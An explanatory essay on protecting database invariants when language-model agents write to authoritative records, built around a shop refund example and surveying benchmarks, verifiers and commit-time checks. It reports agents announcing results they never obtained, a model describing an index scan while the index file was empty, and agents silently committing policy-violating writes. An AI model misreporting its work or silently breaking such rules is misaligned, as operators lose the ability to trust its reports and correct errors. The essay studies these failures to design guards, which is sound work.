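# Guarding invariants when language models write to authoritative system state

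## Authoritative state, invariants and who performs the write

Authoritative state is the stored record that a software system and its users treat as the truth, such as the balances in a bank's ledger, the seats in an airline's reservations database, or the settings a server loads when it starts. If a customer remembers a different balance from the one in the ledger, the bank uses the ledger's figure until somebody corrects it. A change to this record is called a state transition. Traditionally, programmers wrote code in advance to decide on these transitions, and the same input on the same record led to the same change. Developers have begun to hand some of these decisions to language models, along with the job of keeping the record within its rules.

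A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text as output. It keeps nothing between calls, so anything that must last has to be stored outside it. An agent is a software loop that connects the model to that store. *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into taking in the context, planning, using a tool, observing the result, updating memory and continuing. A tool call is a structured request, such as the word "refund" with an order number and an amount. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software executes it. In the programming language described in *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), the language itself runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then continues.

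### A refund assistant with five rules

Suppose a shop's customers can write in plain language to an assistant, an agent that can read the order table and call a refund tool. One customer paid €120 for order 812, and the shop has already refunded €50, so €70 remains. Five rules apply to every refund.

| Rule | Content | A write on order 812 that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refunds never exceed the payment. | A further refund of €80, which brings the total to €130 |
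| R2 | Every refund points to an existing order. | A refund entered under 821, a number the shop never issued |
| R3 | After 30 days a manager must approve. | A €20 refund on day 45 without approval |
| R4 | Each request yields exactly one refund. | Two refunds of €30 for one broken lamp |
| R5 | The request came from the order's owner. | A €70 refund that a stranger asked for |

R4 applies only to requests that the shop should grant, and the shop should refund nothing when asked for €80. Several of the bad writes satisfy every other rule. The two €30 refunds bring the total to €110, which is below the payment, and the €70 paid to the stranger is the amount the shop could still have paid the owner.

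### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every committed state or across every permitted transition. Committing a change means making it permanent or visible outside the system. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described a system state as records and devices with changeable values, together with assertions about those values and the transformations allowed on them. Gray called these assertions consistency constraints.

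For a condition on single states the definition is short. Write s for a state, s → s′ for a permitted transition, and I(s) for "the condition holds in s". Then I is an invariant if it holds in the starting state and

if I(s) holds and s → s′, then I(s′) holds.

By induction, the condition then holds in every state the system can reach. For R1, I(s) is the condition that the sum of each order's refunds is at most its payment. Order 812 satisfies it now, since 50 ≤ 120, and would still satisfy it after a refund of €70, since 120 ≤ 120. A refund of €80 would violate it, since 130 > 120, so R1 can be an invariant only if nobody can make that refund in the system.

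The formula defines an inductive invariant, which is slightly stronger than an invariant. *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) calls a condition an invariant if it is true in all reachable states, and an inductive invariant if it is true at the start and every step from any state that satisfies it preserves it. Lamport adds that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive by themselves. In the shop, suppose the order row carries a running total of refunds, and the refund tool compares each new amount with that total instead of adding up the refund rows. If the rows add up to €120 but the running total reads €50, R1 holds, yet the tool would allow another €70 refund and bring the rows to €190. To prove R1, one has to strengthen it with a second condition, that the running total equals the sum of the rows. Anything that can write to the running total, including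 a language model, can break the second condition while R1 still holds, and the next refund can then break R1.

R1 and R2 are state rules, which can be checked against a single snapshot of the database. Other rules constrain the step from one state to the next. A chapter in *Software Specification Methods* (2006) formally distinguishes state predicates, which are true or false of one state, from actions, which are true or false of a step. An action's formula uses plain variables for the values before the step and primed variables for the values after it. For example, "The refunded total never shrinks" would be written refunded′ ≥ refunded, which can't be checked from a single snapshot.

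Rules about steps, or transition rules, are common in business software. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes a newly registered user whose status must go from Created to Verified before anything else. Both statuses are valid, so only the move between them can be wrong. According to the paper, developers usually check such moves in application code, where edge cases are easily missed, or in database triggers, which are procedures the database runs whenever a row changes. The paper describes triggers as heavyweight and hard to reason about. R3 is also a transition rule. The amount of a €20 refund on order 812 is acceptable, but whether the refund was allowed depends on the day it happened and whether a manager had approved it by then. If someone adds the approval a week later and the table stores no times, the row looks the same as one for a proper refund.

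R4 is a once-only rule, which ties the number of transitions to the number of requests. Two refunds of €30 are correct if the customer reported two broken lamps, but wrong if one report was processed twice. The refund rows look the same in both cases unless each has an idempotency key identifying the request behind it. "Exactly one" means both "at most one" and "at least one". The first can be checked at any time, but the second needs a deadline, because a request that arrived a second ago is not expected to have a refund yet.

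R5 is a provenance rule, so whether it holds depends on where the request came from. An order table usually has no column for that, so a row that reads "812, €70" is correct in every visible field whether the owner or a stranger wrote the message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what long-running agents store, models a stored item as a record with eight fields, including the value, the authority that permitted the item to influence action, and the chain of sources and transformations that produced it. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only the value explicitly, and a system that discards the other fields cannot recover them later.

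### What a database guarantees and what it leaves to the program

Databases guard state transitions by grouping them into transactions. Gray took the idea from contract law, where parties negotiate and then bind themselves all at once, and gave transactions three properties: consistency, atomicity and durability. In 1983, Haerder and Reuter's *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* added isolation and named the four properties ACID.

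- Atomicity: either all the actions of a transaction take effect or none of them does.
- Consistency: a transaction takes a state that obeys the rules to another state that obeys them.
- Isolation: transactions that run at the same time do not see each other's unfinished work.
- Durability: once a transaction has committed, its results survive any later failure.

Consistency is the only one of the four ACID properties that a database engine cannot supply for every program. Atomicity, isolation and durability concern only how changes begin, end and overlap, but consistency depends on what the program is supposed to achieve. Haerder and Reuter write that each successful transaction "by definition commits only legal results", which assumes that the people who wrote the transaction got it right. A transaction that refunds €80 on order 812 can be atomic, isolated and durable and still leave the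 wrong total, which the database will then preserve through every power cut. Haerder and Reuter accept that incorrect transactions are inevitable, and since the database has no control over a transaction after it commits, only another transaction can counteract it.

Later work on databases makes the same division. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) use "consistency" to mean application-level correctness. The classic protection is serializable isolation, which gives concurrent transactions the same result as if they had run one after another. Bailis and colleagues note that it preserves the application's rules as long as each transaction would preserve them when run alone. Developers can also declare some rules to the database, and the paper lists the usual forms as primary keys, uniqueness, foreign keys and checks on a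 single row. R2 fits a foreign key exactly. R1 does not fit a check on one refund row because it adds up several rows. R5 fits none of these forms as long as the database has no information about who sent the message.

In practice, much of a system's integrity depends on application code. Bailis's *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015) is an empirical study of how applications use database safeguards or do without them. It calls rules enforced in the application "feral" invariants. According to the abstract reprinted by Meetup, these were over 37 times more common than transactions in a range of open-source applications built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Up to 86.9% of them, by usage, ensured integrity. The rest could corrupt data, partly because of errors when requests overlapped.

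Correctness therefore depended mostly on the application program, which was never the most reliable part of the system. As early as 1981, Gray estimated that each system had several application program errors a year and about one operator error, and he judged that these had replaced the manufacturer's hardware and software as the main limit on reliability. People had designed, written and tested that application code. When a language model decides on a refund, it takes the code's place, and its transactions are assumed correct by definition even though nobody has established that the model is correct.

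A developer can hand over only part of the business logic. Lin and colleagues expect models to absorb much of it, but they give the model only rules that can be stated in natural language and whose errors are tolerable. Critical rules that a developer can declare become database constraints, and those too intricate to declare stay in deterministic code, which the agent calls as a tool. They keep model reasoning out of the settlement of funds entirely. Under this division, none of R1 to R5 belongs to the model. The model only has to read "the lamp came in pieces, I'd like my money back" and work out which order the customer means and how much the lamp cost.

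### Three arrangements for the write

Systems differ in how far they follow this advice, and the important difference is which component performs the write. The model may compute the new state itself, compose writes that tools execute, or only propose changes that code accepts or rejects.

#### The model computes the new state

Backend-GPT, which won a generative AI hackathon in January 2023, is an early example of a model that computes the state itself. A web application's backend runs on the server and holds the data, and it normally has separate code for each kind of request. As Rickard (2023) describes in *Overview of GPT-as-a-Backend*, backend-GPT instead had one catch-all route and used a JSON file, a text file of structured data, as its database. For each request, the software put the address, the accompanying data and the stored state into a prompt, and the model interpreted them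 as an operation on that state. The demonstration was a to-do list whose endpoints nobody had implemented. Rickard thought backend-GPT could help front-end developers who need a realistic but fake backend to test against, a use in which the state is not authoritative.

Friend (2026), in *The model IS the backend*, applied the same design to a real problem. A teammate had spent two years on an app that tracks the score of ultimate frisbee games and calculates who should substitute between points, but its rules kept failing when players arrived late, got injured or played short-handed. In Friend's version, the browser holds the whole game state. Every action sends Claude the state as JSON, the requested update and a prompt describing how the app should behave, and the app displays whatever state Claude returns. Users can ask aloud for any change, and Friend reports that this removed the risk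 of an unforeseen case breaking the app mid-game.

The model also got the line-ups wrong very often, even though the rotation rules were simple. It fielded eight players, one too many, and at one point put the same player into a line twice. Both errors break state rules of the same type as R1, and the app displayed the bad line just as it would a good one. Friend suspects that a better prompt and more context would fix this. Each action took 5 to 10 seconds, down from about 50 in the first attempt, partly because Friend used a smaller model and partly because the model was asked for only the differences between the old state and the new, which the app then merged in. Friend recommends the approach for a very narrow class of applications that tolerate extreme faults, keep only local state with no need for a persistent backend, and can be slow. A shop's order table doesn't meet the first two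 conditions.

The nokode experiment went further towards a complete web application. *Why write code if the LLM can just do the thing?*, posted in November 2025 by a developer using the name samrolken, describes a contact manager that sends every web request to a model. The model has separate tools for using an SQLite database, sending the response and updating a memory of users' feedback. The application has no routes, controllers or business logic. The model designs the database tables on the first request and generates each page from its address alone. Users could submit forms and the data persisted, but a request took 30 to 60 seconds and cost about $0.05, and the pages looked different from one request to the next. The developer called it "an unserious experiment" and expected conventional code to outperform such a product even if the product were heavily optimised.

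Nokode writes through a database tool, so it is close to the arrangement in which tools execute the model's writes. But the tool enforces none of the application's rules, and the model even invents the table structure, so the model still determines the new state. The author treated speed as the obstacle, and speed improves with each generation of models. For a refund on order 812, speed would be a smaller problem than correctness, because a fast model that returns "refunded: 130" still breaks R1, and no other component in this design enforces R1.

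#### The model composes writes that tools execute

In most assistants with access to a business system, the model specifies the write and other software performs it. The refund assistant emits a call with order 812 and an amount, and the shop's own code inserts the refund row, updates the running total and instructs the payment provider. The model can no longer miscalculate the total or accidentally drop a field, but it still chooses which order to refund, how much and when.

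A small experiment by Lin and colleagues indicates how much the division of labour between a model and a deterministic solver can matter. They asked a live model, Qwen-Plus, to schedule three jobs on three machines directly, in 20 independent trials. Every schedule was well formed, but none was feasible. All 20 put two operations on one machine at once, and 18 also ran operations in the wrong order. The schedules took 8.9 time units on average against a true optimum of 9, so they would have looked excellent to a reader who checked only the format and the totals. Constraints in the database rejected all 20. When the researchers told the same model to hand the problem to a deterministic solver, it did so in all ten trials and reported the correct answer each time. The experiment covers one model on one tiny instance, and stronger models may well schedule three jobs unaided.

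The protection a tool adds depends on which calls it refuses. A policy-permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, so a request to refund €80 on order 812 goes through. A self-enforcing tool checks the call against the rules and rejects this refund. The refund tool could enforce R1 and R2 with a query or two. It could enforce R5 only if it identified the person writing from the login session, since a customer number filled in by the model would only repeat what the model had inferred.

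#### The model proposes and code decides

In the strictest arrangement, the model does not decide whether to commit a change. In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) has agents produce proposals, which only a single authoritative service can turn into effects. This guards against outdated information as much as against agent error. An agent may work for seconds or hours from a snapshot of the data, and meanwhile a clerk may have refunded €40 on order 812 or the shop may have changed its policy. Each proposal therefore lists the facts and policies it depended on, as well as the versions of the model, prompts, tools and verifier involved.

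The service compares that list with the current state. If something relevant has changed, it rejects the proposal as stale and the agent starts again from current data. Otherwise, it runs a verifier, a program that checks the proposal against the rules in force, and only then records the effect for dispatch. If a proposal is submitted again, the service returns the earlier verdict and causes no second effect. If the service is down, the agent waits.

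For order 812, the agent would read that €70 remains and propose refunding all of it. The clerk's €40 refund would go through first, so the service would find that the order had changed and reject the proposal. On its second attempt, the agent would see that only €30 was left. Salas compares this with optimistic concurrency control, a long-established database technique in which transactions run without locks and the system checks for conflicts at the end. The safety argument assumes that every write passes through the service and that the verifier encodes the right rules. Salas says that the evaluation does not establish the verifier's correctness.

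*Beyond Memory* (2026) treats tools, memory services and human operators, as well as the model, as "untrusted proposers". Evaluators and approvers can supply signed evidence, but only a single activation engine can change the state. The engine checks each proposal against the permissions in force before the change, so a proposal cannot authorise itself. Under R3, for example, an agent could not submit one proposal that makes the customer a manager and then approves a refund on day 45 in that manager's name.

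*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) states the division mathematically, describing an agent architecture with two functions. The coordination protocol π selects which role acts next and returns the action that the agent in that role proposes. The commit discipline κ takes the current state, the proposed action and the time, and returns the next state, including the audit log and the queue of cases for review. All the model's unpredictability enters through π. If κ returns a state that satisfies R1 for every action it could receive, then R1 holds however badly the model behaves. A programmer can test or prove this property of κ without running the model.

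One system can use different arrangements for different rules. A refund tool that rejects refunds larger than the payment acts as κ for R1. If the same tool relies on the model to check the date, the model's decision is final for R3.

### Models that write code for later use

A model may also write a program that then runs without the model. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), a system that builds simulations of an environment, a model writes functions for the direct effects of each action, for changes that happen regardless of any action, and for the preconditions that make an action valid. Running this code produces the deterministic part of the next state. The functions output changes rather than whole states because earlier research found that language models predict changes more reliably. Friend also asked for changes, but only for speed.

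A commenter on samrolken's post, Finbarr, suggested a similar design for nokode, in which the model would write code files that answer later requests. A direct request to the model would then be like a cache miss, the slow path a system takes when it has no stored answer. If the model leaves R3 out of the refund function, no order will be checked against R3. But the function exists before the first customer arrives, so people can read it and test it against order 812 on day 45. They can expect the tested behaviour to recur on the same inputs, whereas a model that decides at run time makes a new decision for each message.

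*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a design that combines written code with a model at run time. The code fixes the order of the steps, the branches and the use of tools, and the model works only inside predefined steps, where the code constrains its output. In a refund workflow built this way, the model determines the refund if its step returns an amount that the next line pays out, whereas code determines it if the step returns a category such as "damaged in transit" and code looks up the amount.

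## Silent invariant violations

A silent violation is a committed write that breaks an invariant, either in the new state or in the step that led to it, with no sign of a problem in the tool results or the agent's closing message. A bad refund that the software undoes before committing does not count. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies silent violations of policies in the model's own instructions and distinguishes them from crashes, malformed calls and refusals. The table compares these outcomes, and a false report, for a customer who asks for €80 back on order 812, which has only €70 left to refund.

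| Outcome | What happens | Total refunded | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The refund tool stops before it writes anything. | €50 | An exception in the log |
| Malformed call | The model sends a word where the tool expects a number. | €50 | An error returned to the agent |
| Refusal | The agent explains that only €70 remains. | €50 | None, and the outcome is correct |
| False report | The tool returns an error, but the agent announces a refund of €80. | €50 | An error that contradicts the message |
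| Silent violation | The tool pays €80 and the agent announces it. | €130 | None |

False reports are easy to confuse with silent violations because both end in a confident message. After the false report, the message is wrong but the order table still satisfies R1. The silent violation leaves the order table in breach of R1, although its message correctly says that the customer receives €80. Telling them apart requires checking the database as well as the transcript.

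An agent can make a false report without knowing it is false. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent asserting a specific result it had never obtained. The agents had accepted the faulty data when they first received it, rather than noticing the error and claiming success anyway.

Reads can fail silently too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. Such a failure does not change the database itself, but it can lead the model to make an incorrect write. If the order service wrongly returns an empty list of earlier refunds for order 812, the model can reasonably treat the full €120 as available to refund.

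### The €80 refund with two kinds of tool

If the model sends the call for €80, a policy-permissive tool checks that order 812 exists and that 80 is a positive number. It then pays the customer, which brings the refunded total from €50 to €130, and reports success. Every component has worked as intended, but the shop has paid out €10 more than it received. The shop won't discover the overpayment until somebody adds up the refunds.

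A self-enforcing tool makes one more comparison before writing. Because 50 + 80 = 130 > 120, it writes nothing and returns an error, ideally with the amount still available. The agent can then offer the customer €70. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but here it is visible and does no harm.

Reddy and colleagues found both permissive and strict tools in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline's cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before marking it cancelled, even if the policy forbids cancellation because of the fare class, timing, insurance or an already flown segment. The retail tool raises an error unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid. With permissive tools, the policy exists only as text the model is supposed to follow, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every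 write. In the airline tasks, 78% of a budget model's failures were silent, so the operator could not tell which of those runs to repeat.

### Miscalculated states

A model can silently violate an invariant by getting the new state wrong. This can happen whenever the model itself keeps the record, as in Friend's frisbee app, or when it relies on its own calculations to decide whether a write is allowed.

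Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Enable In-Context Database?*, tested whether a model could stand in for a relational database. Their benchmark, InConDB, has 20 schemas with three to five tables each, some of them linked by foreign keys. The model does not receive the tables. It receives the commands C₁ to Cₖ that produced them, so the current database is

D = Cₖ(…C₂(C₁(∅))),

where ∅ is the empty database. Recording a write is cheap in this format, since one only appends a command, but to answer anything the model must work out the combined effect of the whole sequence. A real MySQL server ran the same commands to supply the correct answers. For queries, the model had to return the right data. For inserts, updates and deletions, it had to say whether the database would accept them.

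The paper illustrates the set-up with a deletion that violates a foreign key. MySQL rejects the command, but the model returns success. The equivalent in the shop would be deleting order 812 while its refund row remains, which breaks R2.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, Mistral and Gemma2-9B, all released by 2024, mostly on sequences of 100 commands. GPT-4o did best overall. When the prompt contained SQL commands and the correct results of the earlier ones, it scored 87% on inserts, 65% on queries, 56% on deletions and 43% on updates. Phrasing the same commands in plain English raised its update score to 88% but lowered its deletion score to 45%. Without the earlier results, it scored at most 42% on any SQL operation.

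The models had learned very little about which deletions the constraints forbid. With SQL and earlier results, every model except Mistral scored between 52% and 56% on deletions, and Mistral scored 16%. The scoring gives equal weight to commands that MySQL accepts and commands that it rejects, so a program that always answered "succeed" would get 50%.

Changes to existing rows caused most of the difficulty. When the sequence contained only inserts, GPT-4o came close to 100% on simple queries. When Pan and colleagues lengthened mixed sequences from 10 to 400 commands, every model's accuracy fell. GPT-4o scored at most 38% on queries that count rows. This result is relevant to R1 because checking R1 also requires aggregating over rows.

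#### Earlier tests of state tracking

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,954 single-step transitions from 31 text games. GPT-4 received the game state as JSON, an action and usually the game's rules, and had to predict the next state. When something in the state had to change, it was right at most 59.9% of the time. Its accuracy was up to 77.1% on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, and up to 49.7% on changes that follow from the environment, such as a cup then filling with water.

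Errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that such errors accumulate. At 59.9% accuracy per step, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would be right throughout (0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that later errors never cancel earlier ones. Four of the researchers also did the task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and got 80% right, compared with about 50% for the model.

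Newer models soon did much better on short sequences. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described people swapping places, people swapping objects, and switches turning lights on and off, then asked models for the final state. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama3-8B typically lost much of their accuracy after about two updates, while GPT-4o stayed nearly perfect up to ten, the most tested. Writing out intermediate steps helped a great deal. After five object swaps, Llama3-70B was right 32% of the time when it answered directly, about the same as guessing among three options, and 82% when it reasoned in writing first.

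*Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell as the number of possible states grew. The largest model tested was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the models that companies now connect to their databases.

#### Results on models from 2026

The most informative recent test separates kinds of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four levels:

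- a variable receives a value once and keeps it;
- later commands overwrite it with new values, such as x = 4 and then x = 2;
- commands change it relative to its present value, such as x = x + 5;
- two variables swap values.

A reader can follow overwrites by finding only the last one, but missing a single increment makes the final answer wrong. The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which a different value could have changed the outcome, and found a median of 0.08 for overwrites and 0.76 for increments. A running refund total belongs with the increments, although the benchmark's variables return to zero when they reach a maximum and a refund total does not.

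The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on constants and overwrites. On increments and swaps, they did no better than chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. At the benchmark's usual density, 10,000 tokens hold several hundred updates. The result is evidence against letting a model track a whole shop's ledger in its context. It doesn't suggest that these models would fail to add €50 and €80, because no single order has hundreds of refunds.

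Some systems fail much earlier. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) studies Jev, a decision model that answers in one pass. Jev found every individual update in a log when asked about it, even in texts of 20,000 tokens. When the answer depended on all the updates, its accuracy dropped from the second update onwards and reached 53–80% after 16. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the right user. A refund assistant with this weakness would find the €50 refund when asked about it but still treat the full €120 as available.

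*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It used probes, small classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activations, to test whether the model keeps track of which objects are in which boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the box being asked about reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), while probes for the whole situation stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model apparently gathers the relevant facts when they are needed and doesn't keep a complete running state. CodeLlama is an old model, and the largest current ones may work differently.

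*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) names two errors that became more frequent in ChatGPT as the number of steps grew. In a "dirty read", the model retains an earlier mistake. (Database engineers use the same term for reading another transaction's uncommitted data.) In a "hallucinated update", the model changes a correct value when nothing has happened to change it. For example, a customer asks about delivery, and the model changes the total in its copy of the order from €50 to €80.

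Storing state explicitly helps models track changing facts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 0.149 on a benchmark of changing facts when working from the full history, and 0.363 with a memory system that kept an explicit state. The best model working from the full history, GPT-5.4-Nano, scored 0.277. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also finds that stored state works better than rereading the log once the log passes a certain length, which depends on the model. An order table already stores state explicitly, provided that ordinary code updates it.

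In Jacob Jackson's claudegres experiment, Claude does all the work of a PostgreSQL database server. A small program passes on the user's commands, and Claude interprets them, plans the queries and writes the table files. In a benchmark run, claudegres completed four transactions in two minutes, all correctly, at about $0.26 each.

Creating an index was harder. An index is an extra file that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Claude registered the new index in the catalogue, and when Jackson asked how it would run a query, it described an index scan with plausible cost estimates. But the index file was empty, and according to the log, Claude had read the whole table. The query would have returned the right rows and no error appeared, so the problem was visible only in the file and the log.

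Claude's most reliable operation was loading 5,000 rows at once, which it did by writing a script instead of producing each row itself. The models in Lin and colleagues' scheduling experiment similarly succeeded by passing the calculation to a solver. In both cases, the model chose the method and deterministic code kept the figures correct.

### Ignored rules

A model can also have the rule and the facts in its context and still write the wrong thing. Suppose the prompt contains R3, the order lookup shows that the customer bought the lamp 45 days ago, and the model pays €20 without a manager's approval. The only error is that the model never compared the 45 days with the 30-day limit.

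Reddy and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model. It attempted 50 airline tasks five times each, while gates checked its proposed writes against the policy. The gates rejected at least one write in 43 of the 250 trials. They used only data that the model could also have read, so it had access to the relevant facts. The count of 43 probably overstates the problem, because some rejections were mistaken. In an audit of several runs, one rule was wrong about 40 of the 42 writes it blocked.

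Customers can make this failure more likely by misstating the facts. In one airline task, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Without gates, the weaker models in the study handled this task correctly at most once in 16 attempts. Reddy and colleagues argue that a more forceful prompt cannot fix such cases, because the model already knows the rule but the customer has misled it about the state. Similarly, a customer of the shop might falsely claim that the lamp arrived last week. The order row would contradict this, but the model would reject the claim only if it gave the row more weight than the customer's account.

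Cooperative customers rarely provoke such violations. Reddy and colleagues tried five checks on WorkBench, a set of ordinary office tasks, when they were looking for a second suitable benchmark. Only one check fired, and it caught an omission. A shop that tests its assistant on polite, honest requests may therefore see almost no violations before launch.

### Facts that never reach the model

Suppose a clerk issued the €50 refund on the payment provider's website, and the order lookup shows only the original €120 payment. The model correctly calculates that €80 is less than €120, and the €80 refund brings the total refunded to €130.

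*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) defines this kind of failure by four conditions: the user has asked for the action; the action is well formed and makes sense given the conversation; the tool results contain none of the information about people, documents and permissions that the policy depends on; and the action violates the policy. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an assistant to send everything in the onboarding folder to a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains a handbook, a computer setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The assistant sends all three files, but the sheet is a headcount plan that the personnel department has put there temporarily and that only that department and management may see.

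Nobody in this example is attacking the system, and the user is allowed to share files. The model received no warning that it could have overlooked.

#### The PhantomPolicy benchmark

Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones around a fictional organisation with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The risky cases fall into eight categories, including folders with one restricted file among several harmless ones, recipients who have left the company, summaries that mix public and confidential sources, and the deletion of an email thread related to an active legal matter. Three people are called John Chen. File names and tool results never reveal a restriction, and the safe cases use the same kinds of action on permitted targets.

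Most of the violations are disclosures, and only a few change stored records. The disclosures still fit the definition of a bad transition because sending a file changes who has it, and no later correction to the database can undo that.

Wu and Gong tested two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini). Reviewers read all 600 runs and judged what the model had done in each. Each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, for a total of 286 out of 300. Each also committed violations in 2 to 8 of the 60 safe cases, where the request was harmless.

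Wu and Gong then put general rules into the prompt but still withheld the facts about individual files and people. Violations in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 25%, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed at 85%. Since the models could not see which file was restricted, the improvement must have come from hints in the wording of the request or from general caution. These figures don't show whether the models became too cautious, because the scores for safe cases count only violations, and a model that refused a proper request would still have passed.

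The system prompt also told the models to be proactive and not to "ask unnecessary questions". Wu and Gong consider this typical of real deployments but acknowledge that it probably raised the violation rates. All the cases concern email and file sharing in one type of company.

#### How Sentinel checks an action

Wu and Gong built a checker called Sentinel to test whether the missing facts would make the violations detectable. Sentinel has a graph of the organisation whose nodes are people, documents, projects and groups. Each node has properties, such as whether a document is internal or a contact is still active. Sentinel treats every outgoing action as a proposed change to this graph.

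For example, an agent reads an overview written for partners and then an internal financial report, and its user asks it to email a combined summary to Tom, who works for another company.

1. Sentinel translates the email into proposed links. Information from each of the two documents would flow to Tom.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the graph, storing only the differences from the original.
3. It adds the links to the copy.
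4. It checks seven invariants on the result. The partner overview passes because partners may read it. The report fails because it is internal and Tom is external.
5. It blocks the email.

Reading the two documents was harmless, so inspecting each step separately would have found nothing. Sentinel catches the violation because it keeps a record of what the agent has read. When an invariant fails, Sentinel either blocks the action or requests clarification, depending on the invariant. It also requests clarification when it cannot evaluate an invariant because the graph lacks a fact. The work grows with the number of proposed changes, not the size of the graph, and a check took less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 nodes.

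Sentinel's verdicts matched those of the human reviewers in 93% of the runs. It raised five false alarms and missed 37 of 304 violations, counting a request for clarification as a miss. A simple filter that searched outgoing text for salaries, prices and similar content matched the reviewers in 69% of the runs. Almost everything it blocked was a violation, but it caught only 40% of the violations.

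The test conditions favoured Sentinel because Wu and Gong gave it the benchmark's complete graph and wrote both the cases and the invariants. They applied Sentinel to finished runs, so the result doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. In another experiment, they randomly removed people and documents from the graph, and recall (the share of violations Sentinel caught) fell from 100% to 87% with 90% of the entries left and to 52% with half left. Without the labels that separate internal from external, recall was 40%.

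Wu and Gong conclude from this that the facts available to a checker limit it more than the sophistication of its rules does. The degradation experiment supports this conclusion for incomplete graphs. But the 37 misses in the main test happened with a complete graph. Wu and Gong attribute them to gaps in the invariants and to model behaviour they had not anticipated, so a company would need good rules as well as good data.

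### Would stronger models make guards unnecessary?

Pan and colleagues end their paper with the prediction that larger context windows and better reasoning will make in-context databases workable, and that these will replace traditional databases in some lightweight applications. A more general argument against guards would run as follows:

1. Silent violations result from errors in the model's reasoning.
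2. Stronger models make fewer such errors, and this will continue.
3. Once the errors are rare enough, checking every write costs more than the remaining errors do.
4. The people who run the system can tell when that point has come.

If all four premises are true, guards will eventually become unnecessary.

There is good evidence that models are getting better at tracking state. GPT-4o handled sequences that GPT-3.5 could not, and the frontier models of 2026 track overwrites over long inputs. Their weakness with increments may not last either. StateBench trained small recurrent models, which carry a compact internal state from one token to the next, on sequences of up to 256 updates. These models then tracked increments correctly over sequences of 64,000. A model can also avoid the problem by writing a script or calling a calculator, and recognising when to do so takes good reasoning. Miscalculated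 states are therefore the failures that stronger models are most likely to eliminate.

Ignored rules should become rarer too, but that does not guarantee that every write follows the rules. If a model applies the right rule in 999 of 1,000 writes and its errors are independent, the probability that 1,000 writes contain no violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A correct check in the refund tool stops every refund that would break R1, whatever the model's error rate. Reddy and colleagues likewise distinguish making violations less frequent from making a known forbidden transition impossible.

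A model can violate an invariant without making a reasoning error if it lacks the deciding facts. Suppose a clerk at one shop has already refunded €50 on order 812 through the provider's website, while nobody at a second shop has refunded anything. The models at both shops receive the same text, which shows a payment of €120 and a request for an €80 refund. The refund is wrong in the first shop, where only €70 remains refundable, and right in the second. Let q be the probability that the model issues the refund after reading this text. It errs with probability q in the first shop and 1 − q in the second, so the two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the model is. A stronger model can do better only by getting more information, for instance by asking a clerk or querying the provider, which requires that someone is available to answer or that the shop has given it a tool for the query.

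Whether a check causes more trouble than the errors it prevents depends on the rule. R1 needs only one addition and one comparison, so even a very reliable model would hardly justify removing it. The case for relying on the model is strongest for policies with many exceptions, because they are harder to encode and a poor encoding blocks legitimate work, as the rule that was wrong in 40 of 42 cases did.

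The shop also has to know how often violations occur, and it has to examine refunds to find the silent ones. If their true rate is p, the chance of finding none among n refunds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about n = 3/p. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would have to examine about 300,000 refunds and find no violation. That would require a reliable check on finished refunds, and for a rule like R1, the shop could have run the same check before sending the money.

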